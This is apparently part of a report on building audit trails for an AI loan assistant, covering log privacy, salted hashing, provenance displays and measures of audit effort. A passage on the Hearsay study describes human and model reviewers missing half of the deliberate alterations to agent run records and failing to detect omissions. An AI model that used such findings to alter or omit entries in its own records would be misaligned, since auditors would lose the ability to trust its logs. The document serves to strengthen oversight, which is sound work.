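The log of the invented loan could contain the owner's home address, the model supplier's confidential instructions, and a letter from the bank's lawyer about the draft of version 8. Under data protection law, the bank should generally hold no more personal data than it needs. The supplier's contract may forbid the bank from disclosing the supplier's instructions. The lawyer's letter is probably privileged, meaning the bank can usually refuse to produce it in court, but the bank may lose that protection if it gives the log to an outsider.

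The bank has four main ways to limit the exposure, and it can combine them.

| Method | In the loan record | What an auditor can still check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The bank blacks out the owner's address | Everything left visible | The bank chooses what to remove, and may remove evidence |
| Separate storage | The log holds a hash of the accounts, and another system holds the accounts | The full accounts, if the bank supplies them | If the accounts are lost, the hash shows only that something existed |
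| Access limits | The auditor gets the keys for this loan only | The entries those keys open | Whoever holds the master key can read everything |
| Hashing alone | The log holds a hash, and the bank keeps no copy | Whether a document produced later is the same one | Nobody can read the original, and some hashes are guessable |

Redaction can conflict with a hash chain, because blacking out part of an entry changes its hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) avoids this by computing each entry's hash from a digest of the contents (another hash) rather than from the encrypted contents. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted contents, marks the entry as redacted, and adds a new entry recording the redaction. An auditor can still verify the chain and see that a decision was made and what the outcome was.

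Bindschaedler and colleagues combine separate storage with access limits. They encrypt the contents of each event under its own key, so an auditor who is investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and cannot open the rest. Software derives the keys in two steps:

batch key = F(master secret, batch number)

event key = F(batch key, event number)

F always gives the same output for the same inputs, which makes the keys easy to manage but hard to destroy. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that deleting an event key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because anyone with the batch key can derive the event key again. By the same reasoning, deleting the batch key achieves nothing while the master secret exists. A bank that has to erase one applicant's data would do better to delete the encrypted contents, including any backups. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not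 claim that destroying keys satisfies the EU's data protection law.

A hash protects confidential data only if the data is hard to guess. Nakrani's software can store a hash in place of a confidential document, and Nguyen and Husain store hashes of the details sent to each tool. Nobody can calculate the original data from a hash, but someone can guess the data, hash each guess and look for a match. If the bank hashes the debt-service ratio alone, a computer can try all 501 possible values between 0.00 and 5.00 in a fraction of a second. A date of birth within the last century has about 36,500 possibilities. A long set of accounts is much safer, because nobody could guess every character.

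The bank can prevent guessing by adding a long random value to the data before hashing:

stored hash = H(random value, 1.15)

The random value has to stay secret. If the bank stores it in the open beside the hash, an attacker can add it to every guess. The bank can keep it with the encrypted contents, give it to an auditor who needs to check the ratio, and delete it when it deletes the contents. The same precaution matters for the erasure method in *aiAuthZ*. The digest stays in the chain after the contents are erased, so someone could recover short, predictable contents by guessing if the digest included no secret value.

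To protect trade secrets, Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers. The model supplier keeps its full log and gives the bank a signed reference to the relevant entry, along with a few harmless details such as the model version. An auditor can confirm that the entry exists and belongs to this loan, but still needs the supplier's cooperation to read it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of their log, partly because suppliers may prohibit customers from recording it.

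Privileged letters are best kept out of the assistant's search index. If one gets in and the assistant retrieves it, the bank can use the "masked" code for absent values to record that an item was retrieved and is being withheld.

Logging affects staff privacy too, because the times and screen contents that could clear the loan officer of blame also let managers monitor the officer all day. Ojewale and colleagues argue that logs should not be used to justify watching workers, and that the log should record who reads it. A bank could store the timing data separately and open it only when someone disputes a decision. Nian and colleagues say they have not established which privacy methods preserve enough detail for an audit.

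### Do provenance displays change what readers do?

A complete record is useful only if people act on what it contains. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against criticism. Participants could question a chatbot about the papers and had about 20 minutes per task.

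Each participant used two displays, one for each task, and the researchers varied which came first. The baseline display worked like the citations in commercial chatbots: clicking a highlighted sentence brought up the source text. The PaperTrail display split the chatbot's answer and the papers into separate claims and matched them. It then showed which claims in the answer had no support and which relevant claims from the papers were missing from the answer.

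| Measure | Source citations | PaperTrail | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |

People trusted the model less when they used PaperTrail but kept about as much of its text. Over half mentioned the time limit, and some complained that the system was slow. One participant said they relied on the AI more because time was short. Participants also found the display cluttered.

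The reliance score needs some care. It is

reliance = 1 − (words changed / words in the longer text)

after software has removed common words such as "the". A score of 0.75 means that a participant changed about a quarter of the words that counted. The formula treats all changes alike, so rewriting a dull paragraph lowers the score far more than correcting a wrong number. In a loan recommendation, replacing a minimum of 1.10 with 1.20 would change one word and reverse the decision. The study therefore shows that participants did not edit more, but not that they missed more errors or caught fewer. The sample was also small, since the researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, for reasons such as rushing, typing gibberish or being held up by the slow system.

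Other experiments had mixed results. In a study by Kim and colleagues, as summarised by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, right or wrong, while sources that people could check reduced their reliance on wrong answers. In another laboratory study, highlighting the model's confidence helped users catch errors. In a further experiment, marking the words a model was unsure about reduced over-reliance, but it often slowed users down and did not reliably help them judge when to rely on the model. The indicator that Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested also helped readers, but only in a version that was always right.

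This evidence favours showing the loan officer the source itself over a paragraph explaining the recommendation. The officer can read "Clause 4.2, version 7, in force: minimum 1.20" quickly and can check it. A fluent explanation may persuade the officer even if the assistant used the draft. But PaperTrail's results suggest that a better display may change a busy officer's beliefs without changing their actions. That is another reason to put a gate on the policy version instead of relying on the officer to notice a coloured label.

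### Professional auditors and audit effort

The NASA participants were experts in science, but they edited text about unfamiliar papers in a short session. A professional auditor applies a stated rule, can demand further documents, and has to justify the finding. Auditors also trace entries in the log back to the bank's accounts to check that the recorded events happened, and trace payments or letters from independent records into the log to check that nothing is missing. The PaperTrail study is therefore a better guide to how a hurried loan officer might behave than to how an auditor would.

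*Hearsay* comes closer to an auditor's task. The researchers had five agent programs run 14 tasks, then gave the records to a human panel and to language models from three suppliers. From the record alone, readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs in ten. But even the best reader noticed only half of the changes the researchers had made to the records, and the two readers that named faults most often could not tell what an agent program had left out. So a reader may give a convincing account of the loan from a log that someone has altered. The researchers could detect omissions and additions by comparing the record with a second one, in which their test environment had logged everything that passed between the agent program and the model.

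Ojewale and colleagues list studies of how auditors actually use audit trails as future work. Such studies need a measure of audit effort, meaning the work it takes to reach a correct finding. One simple version is

audit effort = total review time / number of correct findings

Suppose a reviewer spends 300 minutes on ten loan files with ordinary logs and reaches five correct findings, which is 60 minutes per correct finding. With complete records, the same reviewer spends 240 minutes on ten similar files and reaches eight correct findings, or 30 minutes each.

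The average time per correct verdict is misleading without the error rate. Suppose two of ten loan files comply with the policy, and a reviewer approves all ten after one minute each. The reviewer spends only 5 minutes per correct verdict, but also passes eight loans that broke the rules. Zhao's proposed test avoids this by recording the time per check along with correct verdicts, correct reports that a claim is undecidable, and false accusations.

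Bindschaedler and colleagues roughly estimate a reviewer's effort by counting the irrelevant entries a search returns. They planted failures in artificial logs and searched for one policy check. A text search of the plain log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field in the structured log returned only the relevant entry. At 30 seconds per entry, a reviewer would need about 40 minutes with the plain log and half a minute with the structured one. The researchers wrote both the failures and the searches, and no reviewer took part, so the comparison shows how much a good structure could reduce searching but doesn't measure how much faster an audit would be.

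A bank could measure the rest by planting known errors in copies of old loan files and having its own reviewers check them. Each reviewer would check half the files with ordinary logs and half with complete records, and other reviewers would get the same files with the two halves swapped. The reviewers should keep their normal workload, because the time limit seems to have strongly affected the PaperTrail results.
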